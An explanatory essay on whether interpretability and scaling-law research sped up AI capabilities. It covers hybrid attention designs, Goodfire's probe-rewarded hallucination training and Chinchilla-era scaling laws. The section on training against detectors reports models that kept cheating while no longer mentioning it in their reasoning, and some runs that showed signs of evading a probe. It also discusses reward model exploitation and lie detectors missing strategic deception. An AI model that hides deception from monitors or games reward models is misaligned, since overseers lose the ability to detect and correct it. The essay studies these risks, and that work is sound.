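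Companies then adopted the hybrid design in models that people use. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025 with open weights (anyone can download them), uses ordinary attention in one of every four layers. The others use Gated DeltaNet, a close relative of Mamba that also keeps a fixed-size summary. Qwen3.5 kept this pattern in early 2026. IBM's Granite 4.0 models include hybrids with nine Mamba layers for every attention layer, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models also rely mostly on Mamba layers.

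Other developers chose different designs. DeepSeek kept attention in its V3.2 model, but the model computes full attention between each token and only some of the earlier ones. In January 2025, MiniMax used a less computationally intensive form of attention in seven out of every eight layers of a large model. It returned to full attention that October because those layers had done worse on complicated reasoning. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the architectures of their leading models.

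The prediction in *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art has held up only in part. Neither H3 nor Hyena became dominant, and no leading model seems to have dropped attention altogether. But anyone who took the prediction to mean that the whole approach would fade away would have been wrong. In the same discussion, a sceptic appealed to the "bitter lesson", the observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat designs with built-in structure. Another participant listed some structures that had lasted anyway, including residual connections, which let information skip past a layer, and hybrid layers could now reasonably be added to that list.

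The recall tests also remained in use, at least in places. Before scaling up Kimi Linear, a hybrid released in October 2025, Moonshot AI compared its new layer with rivals on the many-query recall test. Alibaba chose Gated DeltaNet partly because it learned better from context than the alternatives, while IBM and NVIDIA put more weight on speed and memory. But Gated DeltaNet's central idea, correcting an old memory instead of just adding a new one, was already in a language model design that Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in February 2021. They tested it on retrieving values from keys ten months before Anthropic described induction heads, so their interest in recall did not come from that work.

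### Other designs credited to interpretability

Stanford researcher Christopher Potts is less cautious in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, writing that the discovery of induction heads "led to" better state space models, namely Based and H3. He also gives several cases from other parts of the field, two of which involve fewer steps between observation and improvement than H3 does.

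In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus developed a way to show which image patterns excite each part of a vision network. They applied it to the network that had won the leading image-recognition contest the year before. Its first layer picked up very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, and its second layer contained distortions because the first moved across the image in steps that were too large. Zeiler and Fergus made the first layer's filters smaller and its steps shorter, and the new network beat the old one.

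Register tokens have a similar history. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. In 2023 Timothée Darcet and colleagues noticed that a few patches, usually in plain areas such as the sky, had abnormally strong internal activity. The network seemed to be using them to store information about the whole image, and was losing what they had originally shown. The researchers added a few blank tokens, called registers, to hold that information instead. The abnormal activity in the patches disappeared, and the network did better at tasks where every part of an image matters, such as outlining objects. Meta later built registers into its DINOv3 vision models.

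Potts also counts the broad study of attention, whose results have reached widely used language models. Researchers noticed that many attention heads attend heavily to the first token of a text, even when it means nothing. A head has to distribute a fixed total of attention, so when no token is useful, it puts the surplus on the first one. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model reading an endless stream of text fails once the first few tokens drop out of its memory, and that keeping those tokens fixes the problem. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, have a built-in mechanism that lets a head attend to nothing.

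These are good examples of understanding a network and then improving it, but they count as interpretability only if the term is defined broadly. Potts includes loose, intuitive analysis as well as the field's more formal methods, and argues that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. It's hard to imagine a deliberate improvement that wouldn't count under a definition that wide. Even then, these cases wouldn't be spillover, because alignment wasn't the aim. Zeiler and Fergus wanted better image recognition, Darcet and colleagues wanted better image features, and Xiao and colleagues wanted language models that could run for longer. Of the design improvements on Potts's list, only those that go back to induction heads clearly originated in safety research.

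### Inspiration or cause?

In 2023 one researcher wrote that good interpretability tools tend to be debugging tools of a kind known to be very useful for capabilities. In *All of Dan H's Comments + Replies*, Dan H (almost certainly Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, since the profile links to his website) asked for a single example of transparency research decisively influencing a substantial state-of-the-art advance. He described such research's record of capability gains as "pretty much zero". Someone offered Hyena as the "probably-canonical" example.

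Hyena doesn't meet the challenge, since it never became the state of the art across language models. The hybrids of 2025 and 2026 are substantial advances, but they draw on too many other sources for the influence to have been decisive. Zeiler and Fergus come closest, because they used what they saw inside the network to decide what to change, and the result was among the best of its day. But their case is old and involves image recognition, and much deeper networks overtook theirs within about a year. It also isn't an example of alignment research making AI more capable.

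Dan H has also treated transparency research's lack of effect on general capabilities as evidence that it favours safety. That inference was reasonable when H3 had led to nothing further. It's weaker now that widely used models include related designs, even if interpretability contributed only a small part of them.

The commenter who doubted in 2024 that interpretability had made any major difference to capabilities also expected most papers on more efficient attention to be bad until proven otherwise. Another participant was willing to bet against the general claim about interpretability. This person argued that Chris Olah's work had influenced a huge number of people, shaped their picture of how deep learning works, and probably improved many of their decisions about capabilities. They compared it to *Linear Algebra Done Right*, a textbook that many of the best machine learning researchers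 love and that has surely helped, even though nobody can point to a model that exists because of it.

The first commenter accepted that influence of this kind is hard to trace but doubted that it had been large. The most important intuitions in capabilities work seemed to come from elsewhere, and the commenter asked for an example of interpretability research that had changed them. A third person asked whether outsiders would even know if interpretability had helped a company train models much more efficiently. The published record is biased in both directions, because academics have good reason to cite work that makes their designs look principled and companies have good reason to keep quiet about methods that save them money.

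Citations can't settle whether interpretability led to a better design, but dated project notes could show whether the designers changed course after reading about induction heads or found the paper later and used it to explain what they already had. If several groups arrive at similar designs and only one was reading interpretability papers, those papers probably sped up the work by months at most. The history of Gated DeltaNet suggests this, as does the use of associative recall as a test in 2016. But Mamba's inventors did use the induction head task, and a competing group might have taken longer to see why recall mattered so much.

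Removing a component from a finished model, the usual experiment in machine learning, wouldn't show whether interpretability led to the component. Taking the one-step delay out of H3, for example, would show how much the delay contributes to performance, but not whether someone would have thought of it without knowing about induction heads.

A more direct approach would be to repeat the discovery. An experimenter could give several teams the same older architecture, computing budget and deadline, but let only half of them read the interpretability literature or use its tools. With human teams this would be expensive, and most qualified participants already know about the discovery. AI research agents are cheaper to run in large numbers, and a developer could train some of them only on text from before the discovery. If the informed teams reached a design like H3 much sooner, that would be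 good evidence that interpretability sped up the discovery. The experiment could also detect some of the influence attributed to Olah, provided that the uninformed teams had never absorbed the ideas.

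## What happens when interpretability is used to train models?

Interpretability's contribution to a model is easier to measure when developers use one of its tools in training, because they can compare versions of the model trained with and without the tool. In February 2026, the company Goodfire published an experiment of this kind, along with a plan to make such training common. The experiment used a probe, one of the simplest interpretability tools.

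### Reading and changing a model's activity

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property off a network's internal activity. To build one, researchers collect labelled examples, such as true and false statements, run the model on them, and record the activity at some layer as a list of numbers, *h*. They then train the probe to predict the label from *h*. The simplest version is

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

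where *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. If the probe works well, *p* is roughly the probability that the statement is false. This shows that the information is present in the activity, but not that the model makes any use of it.

Steering changes the activity instead of reading it. Activation additions are one example, and the general form is

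$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where *v* is a direction associated with some concept and α sets the strength. A negative α suppresses the concept, as in the test-awareness experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If changing the activity along a direction reliably changes behaviour, the model probably uses that direction, so steering can check what a probe has found.

People mostly use both tools on finished models, but they can also use them during training. A developer can reward a model based on a probe's score, or remove a concept's direction while the model trains, so the model has to learn the task without that concept.

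### Goodfire's plan

Goodfire sells interpretability tools and services, and investors valued it at $1.25 billion in early 2026. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, set out the company's aims in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and train again. McGrath wants them to be able to choose what a model learns from each example.

McGrath gives the example of a text that does basic arithmetic in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic but also starts to talk like a pirate. Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many features that researchers can label, to see which features training on the text would strengthen. These included pirate speech, encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So". Under "intentional design", a developer could have the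 model learn the arithmetic without the pirate speech. Eventually, another AI might follow a written constitution to decide what the model should learn from each example.

Deleting the pirate part of each update fails because the data still reward pirate speech, so the model learns another way to represent it. McGrath's rule is therefore to avoid fighting backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how each weight should change. Goodfire says it has algorithms that follow this rule, but it has withheld some of its methods, partly for commercial reasons and partly because they might be dangerous.

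McGrath expects the approach to help align models and to let them learn from far fewer examples, using feedback in ordinary language. Learning from fewer examples is a capability gain. McGrath denies that Goodfire is trying to build superintelligence through self-improving AI, but that doesn't limit what other developers could do with a more efficient way to train models.

### The hallucination experiment

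A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, tried to reduce hallucinations in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters. They proceeded in four steps:

1. Gemma wrote long answers to about 21,000 factual questions. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out about five million claims and checked them by searching the web. It found support for 65% and judged 23% unsupported, with the rest unclear.
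2. The researchers trained one probe to find claims in Gemma's text and another to estimate whether each claim was false.
3. They asked Gemma to maintain, correct or retract its unsupported claims, and Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Two more probes learned to predict those grades.
4. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained reconsidered claims that the second probe had flagged. A frozen copy of the original Gemma then read each correction or retraction, and the grading probes scored it from the copy's activity. The researchers multiplied this score by ratings for readability and relevance, and used the result as the reward.

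With the probes, rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800 in computing, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything.

On 999 new questions, the full system hallucinated 58% less than the original Gemma. In that system, probes monitor the model as it writes, the model drafts 32 responses to each flagged claim, and the best one goes into the text. Of the 58 percentage points, only 10 came from the trained model hallucinating less by itself, while 13 came from the inserted corrections and 35 from their effect on the rest of the answer. With the same monitoring and corrections but no extra training, the original Gemma hallucinated roughly 31% less. Much of the 58% reduction therefore came from using probes as monitors, which is a less controversial use.

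The training changed little else that the researchers measured:

| Measure | Original Gemma | After training |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU, %) | 69.2 | 67.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA, %) | 26.3 | 27.3 |
| School maths (GSM8K, %) | 72.3 | 73.0 |
| Competition maths (MATH, %) | 23.3 | 23.0 |
| Factual claims per answer | 63.6 | 63.4 |

The last row matters because a model could hallucinate less just by making fewer claims, which this one didn't do. When Gemini compared the two models' answers to the same question, it preferred the trained model's 50.9% of the time. In its blog post *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire reports "no degradation on standard benchmarks", but the MMLU score fell by two points. The maths tests may also have missed some damage, since Goodfire's set-up gave the original model only 23.3 on MATH, while Google had reported 83.8.

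The team also checked whether training had made the probes less reliable. Before training, the hallucination probe scored a false claim higher than a true one 94% of the time. On the trained model in realistic use, about 85% of the claims it flagged were false, and it caught 56% of the false ones. These figures measure different things, so they don't show whether the probe got worse. Prasad and colleagues tested the two grading probes more directly and found that they chose successful corrections just as well from the trained model's own activity as from the frozen copy's. That check used a single training run, and Gemini both supplied the labels for the probes and judged the final results. The researchers audited samples by hand, but an error that Gemini made consistently could still have looked like progress.

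### Is this alignment or capability?

A model may say something false because it lacks the relevant information or because it fails to use information it has. Gemma seems to have had some relevant information that it didn't use. When the researchers used the probes to choose among 256 drafts, they got successful corrections or retractions nearly 15 percentage points more often than when they used Gemma's written ratings of the drafts.

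Goodfire suggests several reasons why a model might not act on what it represents. It might be unsure whether the user wants facts or fiction, or earlier training might have rewarded confident answers over accurate ones. Fixing either of these would improve alignment by bringing the model's aims closer to what developers intend. But the part of the network that checks a fact might also be poorly connected to the part that states it, and fixing that would give the model a new capability.

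Of the false claims that the probes caught, the trained model correctly retracted 36% and fixed 22%. A retraction makes the answer more honest without adding knowledge. A successful correction also makes the answer more useful, and a law firm choosing between two models would reasonably call the more accurate one more capable. The experiment therefore improved both honesty and capability, and it's hard to see how a developer could get one gain without the other.

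How this one result is classified matters less for spillover than who else can use the method. Reinforcement learning works best in subjects such as maths and programming, where a computer can easily check the answer. Goodfire's method may extend it to any quality that a model already represents but that takes people a lot of work to grade. Prasad and colleagues want to try it on sycophancy and on making code less wordy, and only sycophancy is mostly an alignment problem.

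Others have already tried rewards of this kind purely to improve capability. *Mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for RL*, a small experiment, added interpretability features to the usual reward for right answers and raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 64% to 83%. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* advertises about 30% more viable candidate materials from a model that received feedback from its own internals. But in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found that performance collapsed when they made a probe part of the reward, even though the probe identified correct arithmetic solutions almost perfectly.

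This complicates the idea that capability gains come from understanding. Goodfire's researchers needed only a signal that worked. They did not have to explain how Gemma stores facts or why it makes them up, and they describe the mechanisms behind their results as "elusive". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, defended a similar preference for usefulness. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, improving technical scores without learning much about whether the tools would help anyone. It gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and now judges its methods by how well they perform on measurable tasks. McGrath sees the same advantage in intentional design, since developers can measure whether a tool makes training produce what they want.

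Measuring whether interpretability research is useful helps researchers avoid spending years on elegant work that has no use. It also makes spillover more likely unless they choose the measurement tasks carefully, because a tool that makes training produce what its user wants is valuable to every developer. DeepMind's team tries to choose tasks that bear on whether advanced AI goes well, but warns that even these can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions might get an excellent score and still miss strategic deception. Using such a detector as a reward is riskier than using it as a test, because training would favour the lies it misses.

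### The case against training on the detector

Suppose a model tells 100 lies in a test and a probe catches 60. Developers penalise the model whenever the probe fires, and after training it fires only six times. The model may now be telling ten lies, or it may still be telling 100 while the probe misses 94. Developers can't tell which from the probe alone, because it fires six times and the penalty is the same in both cases. In the second case they have also lost a detector that used to work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, made this objection in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz named the practice "the most forbidden technique" and argued that developers should train only on a model's final output.

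The best-known evidence comes from an experiment in which OpenAI researchers penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on a task. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with McGrath and Goodfire's co-founder Dan Balsam, the host says that cheating fell at first but returned with more training, and that the model no longer mentioned it in its reasoning.

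McGrath agrees that the simplest way to train on a probe is a terrible idea. If developers add the probe's score to the loss and let backpropagation run through the probe, training can calculate exactly how to shift *h* so that the score falls. Moving the activity slightly away from *w* is enough, and the model can go on saying the same things. In Goodfire's experiment, the update has the general form

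$$\Delta\theta \propto R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

where *y* is the text the model produced, π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*) is the probability that it would produce that text, and *R* is the reward. The reward is a single number that makes the whole text more or less likely, and carries no instructions for hiding anything from the probe. Because the probe reads a frozen copy, the model can fool it only by writing different text. McGrath's explanation of the result is that Gemma found it easier to stop hallucinating. When the team pushed training too far, the model became incoherent before the probe stopped working.

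This is a good reply for hallucinations, but they are a favourable case. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) points out that a model can easily learn to state what it knows and admit ignorance otherwise, so training easily finds honest behaviour that earns a high reward. Cheating can be harder to train away, because it may earn a higher reward than honest work. The post describes an experiment in which a model solving programming problems had access to the code that graded it. A penalty based on a probe eliminated the cheating in every run, but a minority of runs showed signs that the model was evading the probe.

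Goodfire doesn't claim to have solved this. In the interview, McGrath and Balsam advise against using the method on the most advanced models for now, or to make any model less deceptive. They also mention that Goodfire sells monitoring, so ruining probes would ruin one of its own products.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, offers a different defence in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). He thinks the objection is right about language models, unless interpretability is so good that no bad thoughts escape detection. But human brains seem to do something similar without the same problem. People feel bad when they believe that a distant friend is suffering, so some part of the brain must be reading that belief and turning it into a reward signal.

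In Byrnes's simplified picture, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. Beliefs change when predictions turn out wrong, while rewards change only desires, meaning how good or bad each thought seems. So feeling bad about a friend's suffering doesn't directly teach the brain to represent that suffering in a form the reward system can't read. A language model has no such division, and training can change any of its weights to increase reward.

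Byrnes weakened the claim in a footnote on 13 February. If the system happens to try a deceptive plan that doesn't set off the detector, the reward will make it more likely to try that plan again. Human sympathy has a similar gap, since people can learn to avoid thinking about things that make them feel bad. One commenter suggested applying rewards only to the parts of a language model that hold its desires, but nobody knows whether such parts exist or how to create them without making the model worse. So Byrnes's argument supports research into a new design more than Goodfire's current work. Goodfire's frozen copy does partly achieve this separation, since training can't change the network that the probe reads.

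### Keeping something back for the test

Much of the disagreement is about whether developers will still have a trustworthy way to check a model after training. Anthropic hopes to use interpretability as a test set, an independent check that the model has never trained on. Goodfire proposes using tools that take little compute, such as probes, for training, and slower, more thorough ones for testing the finished model. McGrath concedes that many tools rely on the same assumptions about how networks represent things, which limits how independent the test can be.

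*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), by a researcher at Google DeepMind, questions whether such training would sacrifice much oversight yet, since no existing lie detector seems trustworthy enough. The researcher worries most about retraining a probe every hundred steps or so, which might teach a model to represent things in ways that no probe can read. If the probe is frozen during training, developers can probably build a new one that works afterwards. The researcher also guesses that using these methods purely for capabilities would harm later audits less than using them for safety, because a model has little reason to hide deception when it is rewarded for tidier code but might have one when it is penalised for deception. If so, the uses with the most spillover would be the least harmful to oversight, and a rule against capabilities work would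 steer researchers towards the riskier experiments.

A commenter replied that AI companies have the burden of proof backwards. In the commenter's view, they will use a method that appears to stop cheating unless somebody has shown that it teaches concealment, even if they have no independent detector. The DeepMind researcher thought other people could easily test for concealment, and leading companies would be slow to adopt the method because their training systems are complicated. Another commenter estimated that adding a probe would take a few days.

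The researcher also doubted that Goodfire planned to sell such methods to the leading AI companies, which could work them out for themselves. But The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* describes talks in which OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire or forming a partnership with it.

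## Were scaling laws a safety finding or a recipe for stronger models?

To find a scaling law, researchers train many models of different sizes, record each one's loss, and look for a formula that fits the results. They don't have to look inside the networks, as interpretability researchers do. Forecasters can use the formula to estimate how good a larger model would be before anyone builds it, and developers can use it to decide how to spend the budget for building it. The best-known early work came from OpenAI's safety team, so scaling laws are a good test of whether safety research can end up mainly serving capabilities.

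### Error, size and compute

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion. The loss fell along a smooth curve. For a model with enough data and training time, it was roughly

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *N*<sub>c</sub> is a constant, about 8.8 × 10<sup>13</sup>. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2<sup>−0.076</sup>, or 0.95, however large the model already is. The returns are poor, since halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters, but a developer knows in advance what they will be. Similar formulas held for data and for compute. The shape of the network hardly mattered: the ratio of width to depth could vary by a factor of 40 with little effect on the loss.

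Training compute has a simple formula too. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and training takes about four more to work out how the weights should change. For *D* tokens, the total is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra compute on size. With 100 times the compute, a developer following their formula would use about 29 times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as many tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Over the next two years, other developers built models with up to 530 billion parameters and mostly kept to about the same amount of text.

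### Gopher and Chinchilla

One of those models was DeepMind's Gopher. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, went back to the question of balance and trained more than 400 smaller models to answer it. They fitted the losses with the formula

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the error that no model can get below, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The second term is the extra error from having too few parameters, and the third is from having too little text. The fitted constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Gopher, the parameter term comes to 0.05 and the data term to 0.25. Most of Gopher's avoidable error therefore came from too little text, and a larger Gopher trained on the same text would have lowered the error by at most 0.05.

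Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should double the tokens whenever they double the parameters. DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as much text.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (*N*) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (*D*) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training compute (6*ND*) | 5.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
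| Loss according to the formula | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| General knowledge (MMLU, %) | 60.0 | 67.6 |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BIG-bench, %) | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| Reading comprehension (RACE-h, %) | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions, %) | 24.5 | 31.5 |

A more exact count of operations gives Gopher and Chinchilla the same training budget. The formula's predicted losses for the two models differ by less than 3%, yet Chinchilla did better on 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects and worse on only four. A panel of 73 forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla beat that in March 2022. It also needed much less compute to run, because it was smaller. An automatic classifier rated the two models' text about equally toxic, though Chinchilla did much better on a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions.

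The comparison is imperfect because DeepMind also changed the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and the way it split text into tokens, and it had only two runs at this scale. Several other groups had already relied on the formula's constants when Epoch AI's replication attempt, *Chinchilla scaling*, found that they were a poor fit, so the individual terms above are rough. But Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the best balance in two other ways that don't use these constants, and both estimates also had parameters and tokens scaling about equally.

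The 2020 advice was wrong partly because the training schedule behind it didn't suit short runs. Engineers usually reduce the size of each update to the weights as training goes on, and a run does best if the reduction ends when the text does. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models and measured losses partway through, which made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. Most of their models were also very small.

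Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and this ratio became a rule of thumb. Irhum, in *Thoughts on Chinchilla*, credits the result with an industry-wide shift to smaller models trained for longer. Developers have since gone well past 20 because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with millions of users saves money by training a small model on far more text than the rule calls for.

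None of this required anyone to know why the laws hold. Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure and temperature without describing its molecules, and hoped someone would find the underlying theory. Six years later, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) presented the first theory to predict any of the exponents for real language. It derives how loss falls with more data from two measurable properties of text: how quickly the connection between two tokens fades with distance, and how much each extra token of context narrows down the next one. The origin of the laws is still unsettled. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) reports scaling laws in models trained on random walks, even when the data lacks the power-law structure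 that people often assume is responsible. As with Goodfire's probes, developers benefited from a regularity long before anyone could explain it. If the science-of-cognition framing covers such regularities, capabilities spillover can occur well before researchers understand why they hold.

### What the authors said about safety

Four of the ten people who wrote "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020), including Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. The paper does not mention safety in its introduction or discussion. In the discussion, it recommends more work on splitting large models across many chips and suggests that "big models may be more important than big data."

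In a recorded conversation later released by Anthropic, one of the company's founders says that the scaling work belonged to the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI. The team thought that forecasting AI trends would help people take AI and the problem of safety seriously. Another founder recalls that the early language models weren't smart enough to learn from human feedback, and calls RLHF "the whole reason for scaling these models up". Amodei had similarly told a journalist in 2019 that OpenAI wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values.

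Whether stronger models count as spillover depends on which of these two reasons applies. Someone who only wants to forecast AI progress needs the formula, and any stronger models that other people build with it are a side effect. But someone who wants a model capable of learning from feedback needs the stronger model itself, so the capability gain is part of the plan rather than spillover.

These recollections come from people who now run a company that sells large models, and they can't show what each of the ten authors hoped for at the time. When Kaplan was asked in the same conversation why he worked on AI, he said he had got bored with physics and wanted to spend more time with his friends. The founders haven't always described the work as safety research either. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, Daniela Amodei describes a team known for GPT-3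 and scaling laws that had "also done a lot of different safety research together".

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) states that the team that found the scaling laws led the effort to train GPT-3, "justified in part by these results". It also uses the laws to warn that very capable AI could arrive soon, because more compute reliably produces better models. Kaplan made this argument in almost the same words in a written statement to the US Senate, under the heading "AI Safety Risks". So the people who found the laws have used them both to justify building a stronger model and to explain why stronger models are a worry.

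By 2023 Anthropic had a policy of generally not publishing capabilities research, for fear of speeding up progress. Its definition of capabilities research included work that makes language models more efficient, so the policy would probably have covered the 2020 paper's advice on dividing a compute budget between parameters and tokens.

### How much progress came from scaling laws?

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) calculated how much compute developers saved by switching from Kaplan's balance of model size and training data to Chinchilla's. A model on the scale of GPT-2 could reach the same loss with 1.75 times less compute. For PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, the factor was 4, so a better balance could have saved about three quarters of its training compute.

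In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the corrected balance with other improvements. They could account for a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Replacing the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, with the transformer contributed a factor of 352, the corrected balance 3.7, and everything else they counted 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total, the corrected balance 16% and the rest 12%.

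A factor of 3.7 is a large gain for a change that requires no new hardware or software. Training compute for notable models was growing about 4.1-fold a year, so a developer who kept the old balance would have needed roughly 11 months of that growth to catch up. But the gain happens only once, and it counts as an acceleration only until someone else would have found the better balance.

The 16% estimate is uncertain, partly because Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated to much larger ones. They also assumed that developers followed Kaplan's advice and then Chinchilla's. This assumption has some support, since GPT-3 and PaLM used 1.7 and 1.4 tokens per parameter, close to what Kaplan's formulas recommend. Gundlach and colleagues warn that their estimate isn't causal evidence, and their total leaves out better training data. The Dwarkesh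 Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) estimated from small training runs that better data made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025. Including this gain in the total would lower the corrected balance's share to about 12%. The podcast's experiment may overstate the importance of data for large models, which can make better use of low-quality text.

Safety research isn't responsible for all of this. The gain came after a DeepMind group, whose stated aim was to get the best performance from a given compute budget, corrected the safety team's advice. For about two years, developers who followed the 2020 formulas had built models that were too large and wasted much of their compute. Nobody knows how they would have divided compute between model size and training data without any formula, so it's unclear whether the 2020 paper's advice on that division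 sped up capabilities at all.

The larger effect of scaling laws may have been on how much developers were willing to spend. Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the recent improvement in language models to larger models and datasets, and 5–40% to better algorithms. If scaling laws persuaded companies to pay for that growth, they matter far more than a factor of 3.7 suggests. No study has measured this effect, and the timing supports it only weakly. According to Anthropic, before the laws existed, compute for the largest models was already growing tenfold each year. Ho and colleagues describe a jump around 2018 and 2019, followed by a return to the earlier rate. The laws may still have kept spending from levelling off when the bills reached millions of dollars.

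### What safety gained

The original safety purpose of scaling laws was forecasting, but they forecast loss better than they forecast the abilities people worry about, such as finding flaws in a power grid's software or deceiving testers. Kaplan and colleagues cautioned that smooth improvement in the loss could hide sudden changes in ability. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, note that as models grow, some abilities improve steadily while others level off or get worse. They trained a network to predict scores on 66 tasks from a model's earlier results. Its average error was 2.0 percentage points, against 3.6 for a conventional formula, but this helps only with tasks that already have a test.

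This problem doesn't affect a developer who is dividing up a budget and only wants the lowest loss for the money. The laws are therefore more reliable for improving capabilities than for safety work.

Lawmakers have made more direct use of the link between compute and capability. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's SB 53, signed in 2025, applies to models above 10<sup>26</sup>. A regulator who knows a model's parameter count *N* and number of training tokens *D* can estimate its training compute as 6*ND*. Chinchilla, for example, falls short of the European threshold by a factor of 17. But models below a fixed threshold get stronger every year, partly because of better scaling advice. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and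 colleagues estimate, a model trained just below the threshold two years from now will perform as well as one trained with eight times as much compute today.

Compute limits may still work better than this calculation implies. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest algorithmic gains grow with compute, so limiting compute would probably also slow algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version, in which automated researchers make a leap in algorithms but can't produce arbitrarily large advances until developers have built up the compute to use it. This would affect how suddenly AI could improve itself.

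Alignment researchers have also borrowed the method. In RLHF, a second network called a reward model learns to predict people's ratings, and developers train the main model to score well on it. If they push too far, the main model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a large reward model standing in for people and smaller ones trained to imitate it. When they picked the best of many answers according to a small reward model, the true score followed

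$$R = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where *d* measures how far the selection has moved the model's answers from where they began, and *a* and *b* change smoothly with the size of the reward model. The true score rises until *d* reaches *a*/2*b* and then falls, even though the small reward model's own score keeps going up. This is a real result about a central alignment problem. It also helps a company stop training at the point that gives it the best product.

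Scaling laws for oversight have less obvious commercial value. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues (2025) gave models chess-style ratings in games where a weaker model has to oversee a stronger one. They then estimated how well a chain of overseers would work, with each trusted model checking a somewhat stronger one. For a final system rated 400 points above the first overseer, the estimated success rate was 52% in debates and less than 14% in three other games. These results are discouraging, but a developer needs them to decide how far to trust such a scheme, and they are of little use to anyone who wants a more capable model.

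### Without the published papers

The basic law would almost certainly have become public anyway. Kaplan and colleagues describe a 2017 paper by Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu as perhaps the closest to their own work, and mention that another group's paper with similar predictions appeared just after they had finished theirs. Keeping the 2020 paper secret might have delayed the law's publication by months.

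But the Baidu paper had been public for more than two years, and nobody had responded by building anything like GPT-3. Few teams seem to have both believed the trend would continue and had the money to test it. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that he and his future co-founders were among the first to recognise it. His team already had its results and didn't need to publish them to train GPT-3. Everyone else was convinced after seeing GPT-3. Gwern recalls in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that most observers, Gwern included, were surprised when such a large increase in size didn't run into diminishing returns. If the team's research sped up AI, it probably did so mainly through GPT-3, and withholding the team's paper would have prevented little of that.

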